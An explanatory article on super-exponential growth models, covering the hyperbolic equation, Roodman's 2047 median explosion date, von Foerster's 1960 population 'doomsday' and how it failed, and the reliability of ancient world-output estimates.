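# Forecasting when economic growth becomes explosive: super-exponential growth models and the dates they predict

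## What is super-exponential growth, and how can a formula give it a date?

Super-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate rises over time. The world economy tended to grow this way for thousands of years, with its growth rate rising as it became larger. Several researchers have fitted equations to that history and extended the curves into the future. Many of those curves reach infinity on a definite date. The best-known estimate of that date, by the economist David Roodman, has a median of 2047. Interpreting such a date correctly requires knowing which equation produced it and what that equation assumes.

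### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) puts it at about $74 trillion for 2019 in 1990 dollars, twice the figure for 2000. Doubling in 19 years means growth of about 3.7% a year. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projects somewhat slower growth of 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. At those rates, GWP would double every 21 to 23 years.

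Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. Its doubling time stays fixed, so an economy that grows at 2% a year doubles every 35 years whether it is small or large. Under super-exponential growth, the doubling times shrink. Roodman supposes that humanity's earliest doublings of output took millennia.

Growth can have an end date if each doubling takes less time than the last. *Financial bubbles* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2014) gives a simple example. A population grows at 2% a year until it has doubled, which takes 34.65 years. The growth rate then doubles to 4%, so the next doubling takes half as long, and the rate doubles again each time the population does. The total time is 34.65 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) years. The infinite series in brackets adds up to 2, so the population doubles infinitely many times within 69.3 years. The same sum underlies Zeno's paradox of the arrow,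 which must repeatedly cover half the remaining distance.

### The hyperbolic equation

Economic models let the growth rate rise smoothly instead of in jumps. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the basic equation as

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

which is also the equation behind a 1960 prediction that world population would become infinite in November 2026. Here y is output, t is time in years, and dy/dt is the amount per year by which output is rising at a given moment. The constant s sets the general pace. The exponent B is the scale effect: it determines how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g:

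g = s·y^B

If B is zero, the economy grows exponentially at the rate s, whatever its size. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If B is 0.5, the economy must quadruple in size for its growth rate to double. If B is negative, growth slows as the economy expands. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, based on GWP figures that begin in 10,000 BCE.

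To find output at any later time, one first moves everything that contains y to one side:

y^(−1−B) dy = s dt

Integrating from the starting point, where t is 0 and output is y₀, and rearranging gives

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

The left side is 1 divided by y^B. When B is positive, this quantity gets smaller as output gets larger. The right side falls in a straight line as time passes, and a falling straight line must cross zero. It does so at

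t_c = y₀^(−B) / (s·B)

The left side can be zero only if y is infinite, so t_c is the explosion date. If B is negative, the right side rises forever and there is no such date. If B is zero, the solution is the ordinary exponential, y₀·e^(st), which is finite at every date. Growth with a positive B is called hyperbolic growth, after the shape of the curve.

The formula for t_c becomes much simpler once one notices that s·y₀^B is just the growth rate at the start. Any moment can serve as the start, so at every point along the curve

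years remaining = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

The predicted date follows from the size of the economy and the values of s and B that best fit the historical figures. Halving either B or the growth rate doubles the remaining time. This growth rate is the one the fitted curve gives for an economy of the present size, which may differ from the rate statisticians measure this year.

The same relation holds for anything that obeys the equation. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply it to software that AI systems help to improve. With an exponent of 0.39 and growth of 15.4% a month, the relation puts the singularity 16.65 months away. They offer this number as an illustration, not a forecast.

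Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any positive value of B is enough to give a finite date. Each doubling of output takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before it. When B is positive, this factor is below 1, so the doubling times add up to a finite total. That total can still be very long. With initial growth of 2% a year and a B of 0.01, the formula gives 5,000 years.

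The end date depends, however, on the growth rate rising as a *power* of size. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers output that rises at any rate f(y). The time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(y) from the present level to infinity, which adds up the time taken by each small step upward and may or may not be finite. It is infinite in Ord's example, where the proportional growth rate equals the logarithm of size. Each doubling then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it, and the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series whose sum has no limit. Output grows as a double exponential, faster than any exponential, yet remains finite at every date. Roodman notes that a model of long-run development published by Ronald Lee in 1988 has double-exponential solutions. The end date therefore comes from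 the power form, and ancient output figures can show acceleration without settling whether the curve that continues them has such a date.

### A worked example

If B is 0.5 and growth starts at 2% a year, the remaining time is 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years. The table is a calculation from the formula, not a forecast. Its last column shows an economy that keeps growing at 2%.

| Year | Growth rate | Years remaining | Output (start = 1) | Output at a constant 2% |
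|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 50 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 75 | 8% | 25 | 16 | 4.5 |
| 87.5 | 16% | 12.5 | 64 | 5.8 |
| 93.75 | 32% | 6.25 | 256 | 6.5 |

The growth rate doubles and output quadruples each time the remaining time halves. Growth takes half of the whole period to rise from 2% to 4%, and nearly all of the increase in output comes in the last dozen years. Because growth keeps speeding up, output first doubles after 29 years, not the 35 it would take at a constant 2%.

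### Explosion, 30% growth and visible acceleration

Discussions of these models often run together three different dates.

The explosion date, year 100 in the example, is when the formula gives infinite output. One year earlier, output is 10,000 times its starting size, and one month earlier it is 1.44 million times. The economist Robert Solow, whose models of steady growth became standard, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to exceed every bound eventually and another for it to do so before Christmas. People who work with hyperbolic models largely accept his point. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes output will become infinite. Roodman observes that innovations take time to spread, which rules out infinite output but not very large output. Johansen and Sornette treat the date as the sign of an abrupt change to another pattern of growth. On any of these readings, the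 equation stops being accurate at some time before the explosion date, but we can't work out from the equation how long before.

Explosive growth, by contrast, means GWP growth of at least 30% a year, a threshold taken from Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. That is about ten times the present rate and would double output in under three years. The example economy reaches it around year 93. According to Davidson, the median date for the first year of such growth in Roodman's model is 2043, some years before the explosion itself. A forecast of 30% growth is a weaker claim than a forecast of infinite output, because an economy growing at 30% is still finite and could in principle exist. But it is still a long extrapolation, to a rate the world economy has never come near.

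The year in which acceleration becomes visible has no standard definition and depends on how noisy the figures are. In the example, growth rises from 2% to 2.2% over the first ten years. The IMF's projections for 2026 and 2027 differ by twice that amount, so a decade of true hyperbolic growth could be mistaken for ordinary fluctuation. Growth doesn't reach 3% until year 33. Sornette and Cauwels call hyperbolic growth deceptive for this reason. In their comparison of two curves, the hyperbolic one is flatter than the exponential one for most of its course and becomes steeper only towards the end.

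Li and colleagues calculate how much evidence an observer would need to tell a constant pace of improvement from an acceleration of known strength. They consider a favourable case, in which the observer knows the initial pace and the exact arrival time of every new improvement. The number of arrivals needed is proportional to the inverse of the acceleration's strength raised to the two-thirds power, so an acceleration one-eighth as strong takes about four times as many arrivals to detect. Annual GWP figures provide less clean information. Because a hyperbolic path accelerates less when it is far from its end, several decades of apparently steady growth are weaker evidence against a path whose end is distant than against one whose end is close. Any test of the models against recent data must account for how much acceleration they predicted for that period.

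### What a median date means

The equation above gives a single date. But plagues, wars and lucky inventions also affect growth, and the values of s and B are estimates, so a more realistic model gives a range of dates with a probability attached to each. Roodman simulated 10,000 futures from the GWP level of 2019. If such futures are sorted by explosion date, the date of the 1,000th is the 10th percentile, which means the model gives a 10% probability that the explosion has happened by then. The date of the 5,000th is the 50th percentile, or median. A median of 2047 therefore means a 50% probability that the explosion happens by 2047, not that it will happen in that particular year.

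Davidson's median date for the first year of 30% growth is 2043, with a 10% chance that it comes before 2034 and a 10% chance that it comes after 2065. This 80% range extends 9 years below the median and 22 years above it. Some lopsidedness is expected because the remaining-time formula divides by B. With growth at 2%, raising B from 0.5 to 0.6 brings the explosion 17 years closer, while lowering it to 0.4 delays it by 25 years.

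This is also a reason to quote medians rather than averages. If B might be very close to zero, a few possible futures have explosion dates so late that they dominate the average. Li and colleagues prove that in their model the average waiting time can be infinite even when an explosion is certain. The median doesn't depend on how late the latest dates are.

All of these probabilities assume that growth follows the model. Roodman's simulations allow for random shocks and for error in the estimated parameters, but not for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form. Someone who thinks the equation is unlikely to describe this century should give its dates little weight, even if the range between the percentiles is narrow.

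### The long record and the recent one

Recent growth gives reason to doubt the form of the equation. Davidson reports that in the GWP series Roodman compiled, growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. With B at 0.55, the hyperbolic equation would space these tenfold increases about 5,500 years, 550 years and 55 years apart. The first two intervals are close to the historical ones, but the third should have brought growth of 30% by about 1960, and growth is still near 3%. (Roodman's own date lies in the future because output in the nineteenth century ran ahead of his fitted curve.) Meanwhile, income per person in the richest economies has grown at a nearly constant rate. Davidson puts it at about 2% a year for 150 years, and Roodman gives an average of 1.7% for the United States since 1820. Growth thus appears to accelerate over ten thousand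 years of data, but not over the last century or so, when the data are most reliable. Davidson would rely more on the recent record to forecast the near future, and increasingly on the long record for more distant dates. Roodman finds the steadiness harder to explain than the acceleration, and finds it difficult to rule out that it is a temporary departure, lasting a century or two, from a much older trend.

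## What did the first fitted models predict, and what happened?

*Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*, fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates, rather than economic output, and found that it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and Mora and Amiot were his students. We can now compare their formula with more than sixty years of later data.

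### Cooperation as a cause of faster growth

The argument starts from population biology, where a population grows exponentially if births and deaths per head stay constant. Biologists usually assume that the growth rate falls as numbers rise, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. If the rate falls in a straight line as the population rises, the population follows the S-shaped logistic curve, which levels off. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes follow this curve reasonably well.

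Von Foerster and colleagues suspected that humans do the opposite, and they borrowed the language of game theory to say why. Creatures that can't communicate play a game with many players, in which one player's gain is nearly always another's loss. People who can communicate form coalitions. In the extreme case the whole population acts as one player with nature as its only opponent, and a bigger coalition may play better. The growth rate per head, a, would then rise with the number of people, N:

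a = a₀·N^(1/k)

This is the hyperbolic equation of the previous section, with population in place of output and 1/k in place of B. Its solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K is a constant and t₀ is the explosion date. The authors named that date "doomsday" and the years left before it "dooms-time".

The weak point is the idea of a worldwide coalition. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, say that the inhabitants of Central Asia, Tasmania and Hawaii were plainly not in adequate communication between the years 1 and 1500. They think historians had good grounds for ignoring the physicists who wrote most of these models. But they also defend the idea. By the end of the first millennium BCE, they argue, a belt of farming societies stretched from the Atlantic to the Pacific and included most of the world's people,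 and iron-working could cross it within a few centuries. Tasmania had about 4,000 inhabitants, too few to affect the world total. This defense is convincing, but it supports a weaker claim than the original one, because societies that pick up each other's inventions over several centuries are not acting as a single player.

### The fit, and the joke in the date

The authors found 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding those that seemed to be copied from one another. They then chose the three constants by least squares, the method that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

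- t₀ = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years
- K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, plus or minus 0.14 × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

Because k is so close to 1, B is also about 1, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The curve typically differed from the data by about 7%.

They also tried to show that the date was stable. They calculated that, with the population evidence available in his own time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula works less well for the distant past. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago, which is conceivable, but it puts the first single human about 200 billion years ago, some eight times the age of the universe as then estimated. They reported this too, and said that the assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back.

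The exact day was a joke. The fitted date was 2026.87, with an error margin running from 2021 to 2032. One hundredth of a year is nearly four days, so even the figure itself could mean any day from about 12 to 16 November. From those days, von Foerster and his co-authors chose Friday the 13th, which was also von Foerster's birthday, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* points out. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really expect an infinite population. The historian Alan MacEachern, who has read von Foerster's papers, writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a stage magician before he emigrated.

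The joke had a serious purpose. The authors thought that people who feared famine had misread the record, because food production had kept up with population through several technological revolutions. Our great-great-grandchildren would not starve, they wrote, but would be "squeezed to death". (In a draft that MacEachern found, they choke instead.) With the land area given in the paper, the formula reaches one person per square metre only about eleven hours before population becomes infinite. The authors wanted a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, which would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or just over two children per family.

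### The replies in *Science*

Mathematicians and demographers wrote in to object. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), also by MacEachern, quotes two of their verdicts, "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". *Science* printed two batches of letters in 1961, and in April 1962 it published another article by the same three authors on how projections differ from forecasts. Von Foerster conceded nothing. MacEachern found in the archives that he wrote the replies to the letters alone, and that he had to hurriedly revise a withering answer to one letter after learning that its writer had been joking.

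Harold Dorn was as dismissive in *Science* in 1962. He expected the forecast to set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026). The forecast took about thirty years longer to fail than he expected.

Demographers raised a better objection, The Week reports, which was that the human population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This is true, and it proves that the formula must fail before t₀, but it barely narrows down when. Since each doubling takes about half the remaining time, the formula doesn't reach a nine-month doubling until the spring of 2025, when it gives a population of some 120 billion. The limit alone therefore gave no reason to doubt the curve for the year 2000. The birth rate fell long before growth could have reached this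 limit.

### Thirty years on schedule

The formula did well for a long time. In a retrospective on the paper in *Science* in October 2026, the economist Javier Birchenall found that the formula beat the conventional projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which kept underestimating population growth. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) summarises his essay. In earlier follow-ups in *Science*, James Serrin asked "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975, and Stuart Umpleby reported in 1987 that world population was "Still Ahead of Schedule". Umpleby lists both in *Papers on World Population*. Textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation, usually without questioning it.

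By 1987, the population growth rate had been falling for more than two decades. IBTimes UK puts its peak at about 2.3% a year in 1963, only three years after the paper came out. Yet population in 1987 was still ahead of the paper's forecast.

The formula's growth rate is k divided by the years remaining until the doomsday date, which comes to 1.6% for 1963. The real rate was far higher, at 2.3%, which the formula doesn't reach until late 1983. This faster growth in the early 1960s built up a surplus of people over the formula's figure, so growth could slow for years before the surplus disappeared. The formula looked successful to anyone who compared it only with total population, but comparing growth rates would have shown by the 1970s that the acceleration had turned into a slowdown.

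The formula's prediction overtook the actual population in the early or middle 1990s. SciTechDaily dates the change to around 1993, while Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still has the actual population ahead in 1994. These accounts hardly conflict, because the predicted and actual populations were close together near the crossing. The formula gives 5.6 billion for the middle of 1993. When Willms added the population figures since 1960, he found that the data no longer supported the model. He proposed a family of curves that level off, with five adjustable constants instead of von Foerster's three.

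After the crossing, the gap between the formula and the actual population widened fast. The formula gives 27 billion for the start of 2020 and 76 billion for the middle of 2024, when the United Nations estimate was 8.2 billion. In October 2026, a month before the predicted date, Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) put the population at about 8.3 billion, a level the formula reaches in 2004. The formula gives roughly 2 trillion for that week.

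The cause was a fall in births. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to SciTechDaily, which is almost exactly the cut recommended in the *Science* paper. But the fall had little to do with the paper. It was part of the demographic transition, in which populations have fewer children as they become richer.

### From population to output

Population growth is limited by how many births are possible, but it is less clear that economic output has a limit. Later researchers applied the same mathematics to the economy, including Johansen and Sornette in their 2001 study of singularities in world population and economic indices.

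Korotayev and Malkov worked with the estimates of world gross domestic product (GDP, here the same thing as GWP) that the economic historian Angus Maddison published in 2001. They took the figures from the year 1 to 1973 and found that the best simple description was

G = C / (t₀ − t)²

with t₀ at 2005.56. Had von Foerster owned these figures, they remark, he could have announced an "economic doomsday" for Saturday 23 July 2005. Nobody made that forecast at the time. Korotayev and Malkov calculated it in a paper of 2012, when the day had already passed without incident.

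Squaring the denominator corresponds to a B of 0.5, close to the 0.55 that Roodman later estimated from a longer record. The paper also tries the unsquared curve, for which B is 1, and fits both curves to population. The table gives the results. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Series, years 1 to 1973 | B | R² | Year of infinity |
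|---|---|---|---|
| World GDP | 0.5 | 0.9986 | 2005 |
| World GDP | 1 | 0.9956 | 1987 |
| World population | 1 | 0.9991 | 2014 |
| World population | 0.5 | 0.9963 | 2065 |

A high R² is poor evidence for a date. Every curve accounts for more than 99% of the variation, but the date varies by 18 years for GDP and by 51 years for population depending on the choice of B. Even the best population curve ends in 2014, well outside the error margin that von Foerster and colleagues gave when they fitted the same equation to older estimates.

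The fit is also weaker evidence about the distant past than it looks. For the year 1, the best-fitting GDP curve gives an output of $4.3 billion in 1990 dollars, while Maddison's estimate is $102.5 billion, 24 times as much. The unsquared curve has a lower R² but comes much closer, at $115 billion. Least squares measures errors here in dollars, and an error of $98 billion in the year 1 is small compared with an output of some $16 trillion in 1973, so the last few decades largely determine which curve fits best.

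Korotayev and Malkov have an explanation for the squared form that deals with part of this problem. They divide income per person into a minimum, m, at which a population just replaces itself, and a surplus, S, above it. They set m at $440 a year. Two equations then describe how people and surplus grow together:

dN/dt = a·S·N

dS/dt = b·N·S

The first makes population grow faster when people have more to spare. The second makes the surplus grow faster when there are more people, because more people means more potential inventors. (The economist Michael Kremer had worked out a similar model in 1993.) World output is subsistence, m·N, plus surplus, S·N. In the long run both N and S rise in proportion to 1/(t₀ − t), so S·N rises in proportion to 1/(t₀ − t)². In the year 1, however, the surplus was only about $4 a head, and nearly all output was subsistence. A curve built for the surplus therefore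 misses ancient output badly, and the full model must include m·N.

After 1973 the squared curve soon becomes much too high. It implies growth of 6% a year in 1973 and 13% in 1990. For the start of 2000 it predicts output of about $560 trillion, while Roodman's figures imply about $37 trillion.

The paper stops in 1973 because, it argues, the first equation holds only while the world is fairly poor. As income per person rises from $440 towards $3,500, better food, sanitation and medicine cut the death rate while the birth rate stays high or even rises, so population grows faster. Above that range, the death rate has little further to fall and the birth rate drops sharply. The correlation between surplus and world population growth reverses accordingly, from 0.96 for the years 1 to 1973 to about zero once the surplus is between $2,400 and $3,500, and −0.995 when it exceeds $4,800. The richer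 period, according to the paper, needs a different equation, which its authors developed elsewhere.

This is a reasonable account of why the pattern ended. But it means the authors already knew where the pattern broke when they chose where to end their data. Because their model describes an era that was already over, its close fit can't count as a successful forecast.

### Why a good fit gave no warning

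The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." The 24 population estimates contained no sign of the change because they covered only the past, and for two thousand years larger populations and better techniques had gone together with faster growth. The margin of 5.5 years measured only how far the estimates were scattered around the curve.

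The tests with Charlemagne and Napoleon didn't reveal the coming change either, since both men lived before it. In Birchenall's less favorable test, an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend of the Neolithic (early farming) would have expected population to reach its present size by the year 1000. Growth evidently fell behind that earlier curve and sped up again later. The example gives reason to doubt any single predicted date, but it also shows that a missed date doesn't prove that acceleration has ended for good.

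Korotayev and Malkov show that in 1975, among countries with incomes above $3,500 a head, the richer ones already had lower birth rates and slower population growth. The series that von Foerster and colleagues had fitted didn't show this pattern, because it was a world total that combined these countries with poorer ones whose populations were still accelerating. In 1975 that total was still higher than their model had predicted.

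## Where do figures for ancient world output come from, and can they be trusted?

A GWP series that begins in 10,000 BCE is the product of two others: an estimate of how many people were alive at each date, and an estimate of how much the average person produced in a year. Nobody recorded either at the time. Roodman's series, which gives the median date of 2047, opens with 4 million people at $400 each:

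4,000,000 × $400 = $1.6 billion

These are international dollars at 1990 prices. An international dollar, as Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025) explains, is a hypothetical unit that should buy the same quantity and quality of goods in any country and any year. An income of $400 therefore means living on what about $1.10 a day would have bought in the United States in 1990. The figure is Maddison's estimate of subsistence, and Roodman applies it to 10,000 BCE and all earlier dates. Some later rows of his series show how the sources change:

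| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person | GWP (billions) | Source of the income figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 | Assumed subsistence |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | $404 | $2.0 | Interpolated |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | $444 | $22.2 | Interpolated |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | $78.4 | Maddison |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 | Maddison |
| 1300 | 360 | $551 | $198 | Interpolated |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 | Maddison, revised |
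| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 | Maddison, revised |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 | Maddison, extended with IMF growth rates |

Roodman's preferred version for fitting has 36 figures, 21 of them for dates before 1500, and 18 of those 21 use interpolated income per person. The interpolation has a limited effect on the output figures because income per person hardly changes in the early part of the series. From 10,000 BCE to the year 1, population rises 42-fold and income per person by 17%, so almost all of the 49-fold rise in output comes from the population estimates.

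### Counting people who left no census

Roodman takes his population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1400 from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones had a few ancient censuses to work from, such as those of China and Rome, but they admitted that they had occasionally guessed at other figures.

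A longer version of Roodman's series goes back to 1 million BCE, using three figures that Edward Deevey published in *Scientific American* in 1960. Deevey multiplied inhabited area by population density. For 300,000 BCE, he used 85 million square kilometres and 0.012 people per square kilometre, which gives about 1 million people. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) dismissed such numbers as "forty year old speculations" and preferred a more recent estimate of half a million people for an even earlier period. But Roodman found an arithmetic error in that estimate. The area and density it assumes multiply to 9.65 million people, nearly 20 times the published result. Roodman kept Deevey's figures in the longer series because he had no better ones, but his preferred fit leaves them out.

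*We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) argues that McEvedy and Jones's population figures before 1500 are, for most countries, little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones's own text supports this. They say there are almost no data for Germany until the late Middle Ages and nothing to calculate from in the Maghreb before the 19th century, yet they give totals for both. Their estimates for Burma start in 400 BCE, though their earliest evidence is a count of houses in 1783. They assume Afghanistan had half of Iran's population in every year before 1900, and they give 35% of all countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000.

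Many economists have used these figures to compare countries, and some of their results depend on the guesses. One well-known paper, which split McEvedy and Jones's regional totals for Africa into modern countries, found that the arrival of the potato raised populations in the Old World. When Guinnane removed those countries, he could no longer distinguish the potato's effect from zero.

Some of these problems don't affect a world total. It doesn't depend on how a compiler divides West Africa, and rounding to the nearest 5 million makes little difference to a total of 190 million. Even a large dispute about one region can have little effect. According to Guinnane, early twentieth-century estimates of the population of North America north of Mexico before European contact ran from 1.2 million to 18 million. The gap is about 4% of the world total for 1500. Roodman notes that Eurasia dominates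 the total throughout.

Guinnane's evidence about the world total is more damaging for anyone fitting a curve. McEvedy and Jones defended a low figure for the year 1 because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone accepted, so they chose the number to suit the shape they expected. They also tended to infer a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. In those cases, an output estimate based on population partly reflects their opinion of the economy.

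### Why agreement proves little

Roodman reports that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap. This agreement offers little reassurance, because most authors copied, adjusted or extended their predecessors' work. Newberry (2023) traces some of the borrowing in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* Michael Kremer's 1993 series and Maddison's figures for years before 1500 both rely mainly on McEvedy and Jones, who relied heavily on a 1948 book. McEvedy and Jones based their estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE partly on the population density of modern gorillas. Newberry concludes that all long-run estimates of world population are of "surprisingly poor" quality.

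The agreement about more recent centuries has a similar history. Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002), in *Historical Population Estimates*, credit the consensus on world population since 1650 largely to one scholar, Walter Willcox. They write that he particularly wanted to show that population grew in the seventeenth century, as evidence that European expansion had affected the whole world.

When researchers work separately, their estimates can differ enormously. *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (Book and Sword, 2025) reports that estimates of that population differ by a factor of 20. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), the economist Brad De Long found one estimate of world population in 5000 BCE that was eight times the others. The others were close together, but he warned that this didn't make them correct.

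### Filling in the incomes

Maddison gives world incomes for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, but Roodman needs them for many dates in between. He assumes that, within each period, every doubling of population changes income by a fixed percentage, which he chooses to match the incomes at the known dates. A doubling raises income by about 3% before the year 1, lowers it by 4.5% between 1 and 1000, and raises it by 56% between 1000 and 1500.

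The last of these rules gets the Black Death wrong, as Roodman himself points out. Historians think that average income in Europe rose after the plague, but in the series, world population falls between 1300 and 1400, so income has to fall too, from $551 to $541. The fixed points can also be revised. After new research on Western Europe, Roodman's figure for 1500 is $625, where Maddison had $566.

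De Long instead filled the gap using Thomas Malthus's theory that extra income allows more children to survive, so the population grows until it is poor again. From the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, world income per person was $1,165 higher for every additional percentage point of annual population growth. De Long applied this relation to Kremer's population figures to estimate income per person at each ancient date. He wrote that lack of data forces economists to "make data up out of thin air" (reprinted in Equitable Growth, 2014).

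He did have evidence that ancient people were very poor. A preindustrial population with plenty of food can double in a generation, but world population grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345. Skeletons indicate that men in preindustrial societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 inches today. This evidence is good reason to think most people lived near subsistence, but it isn't precise enough to tell an average of $400 from one of $500.

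Roodman objects that De Long's relation comes from a period when the world was escaping the condition Malthus described, and may not hold for earlier millennia. Between the years 1 and 1000, income falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's figures but rises from $404 to $494 by De Long's method. Newberry nevertheless prefers De Long's approach, because the older alternative assumes that income was constant before 1500. The choice makes little difference to total output, because the two sets of incomes differ by at most 14% in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Hanson defended the whole exercise on the same grounds, arguing that if income was nearly constant, a reasonable population estimate yields a reasonable output estimate. The reliability of the output figures therefore depends mainly on the population figures.

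De Long also made a much larger adjustment to the recent figures. He estimated that about three-quarters of present spending goes to kinds of goods that didn't exist in 1800. He took this to mean that the range of goods had quadrupled, so he multiplied income growth since 1800 by four, a step he called "somewhat" arbitrary. He also published a version without the adjustment. Roodman leaves the adjustment out because goods also improved between 800 and 1800, by an amount he can't measure.

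### From error ranges to weights

Roodman took a measure of the uncertainty from HYDE, a database of past population and land use that climate researchers use. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017), which presents the database, puts world population in 10,000 BCE at 4.4 million, within a range from under 10,000 to 8.9 million. Roodman doesn't use HYDE's population figures themselves, because they come largely from McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and another compilation, with gaps filled by interpolated values that would wrongly count as additional evidence in a statistical model.

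He does use their error ranges. If h is the range as a fraction, so that ±75% is 0.75, each figure gets the weight

1 / (1 + 2h²)

The 2 is there because the model uses the change from each figure to the next, and both figures may be wrong.

| Date | HYDE range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | ±100% | 0.33 |
| 1 CE | ±75% | 0.47 |
| 1700 | ±25% | 0.89 |
| 1900 | ±5% | 0.995 |
| 2000 | ±1% | 0.9998 |

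The oldest figure thus counts a third as much as a modern one, which is generous for a number whose true value could be anything from almost nothing to double the estimate. Newberry quotes a range of ±95% for 10,000 BCE from the published paper, but that would raise the weight only to 0.36. The compilers based the ranges partly on their own judgement. They advise treating them with care and attach no probability to them. The ranges describe errors in population, but Roodman applies them to output without a separate allowance for errors in income.

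Roodman derives the formula by assuming that errors at successive dates are independent, but they are related when compilers work backwards from a later total or choose figures to fit a curve. Giving such figures less weight reduces their influence but doesn't remove a bias they share.

### Errors that bend the curve

Bret Devereaux, a historian of the ancient world, writes in ACOUP's *How Many People?* (2023) that the McEvedy and Jones atlas is "mostly built on sand", but that social scientists rely on it anyway. Guinnane considers any statistical result that rests on the atlas unreliable.

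The reply is that the errors are small compared with the total change. Output in Roodman's series rises about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019, or between 15 and 16 doublings. If the figure for 10,000 BCE is twice as high as it should be, the error is one doubling, and correcting it would raise average growth from then to the year 1 from 0.039% to 0.046% a year.

The acceleration itself would remain even if the errors were much larger, and no plausible revision of the ancient figures would turn the whole record into steady exponential growth. If the population in 10,000 BCE was only 10,000, and the figure for the year 1 is too low by HYDE's full margin, making the true number 294 million, then ancient growth was about as fast as the ranges allow. It still averaged just 0.1% a year, and the world economy has grown at more than 30 times that rate since 2000.

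If the output figures for every date are too low by the same factor k, the growth rates between them are still correct. In the equation g = s·y^B, correcting the figures changes the constant s to s/k^B but leaves B and the explosion date the same. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether output is measured in 1990 or 2020 dollars.

Errors do harm when they differ between dates, because they change the growth rates and therefore the shape of the curve. De Long's fourfold adjustment is an example. Applying it to every year would have left the predicted date unchanged, but he applied it only after 1800, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth for two centuries. Modern statistics can contain this kind of error even where the population counts are good. The economist Charles Jones calculates in *Growth Over the Very Long Run* that if official figures miss one percentage point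 of growth a year, the roughly tenfold rise in American incomes over 125 years was actually more than thirtyfold.

Roodman tested how much the predicted date depends on the ancient figures by raising the estimates of output in one run and lowering them in another, with larger changes for earlier dates. The figure for 10,000 BCE changed by a factor of 2.7, the figure for the year 1 by 2.1 and the figure for 1700 by 1.3, while the figure for 2000 barely changed. The median explosion date moved by only three or four years.

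This is fairly strong evidence that the date doesn't depend on whether the ancient figures are all too high or all too low. The test doesn't cover errors that make one figure too high and the next too low, which distort the growth rates between neighbouring figures more. In the series, output grows by about 0.04% a year from the year 1 to 1000. If the figure for the year 1 is wrong by HYDE's margin of 75% and the figure for 1000 is right, growth could have been anything from 0.18% a year to slightly below zero. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the world economy grew or shrank in the first millennium, and they are a weak basis for deciding whether growth sped up smoothly or in jumps, a question that Ben Garfinkel took up in 2020.

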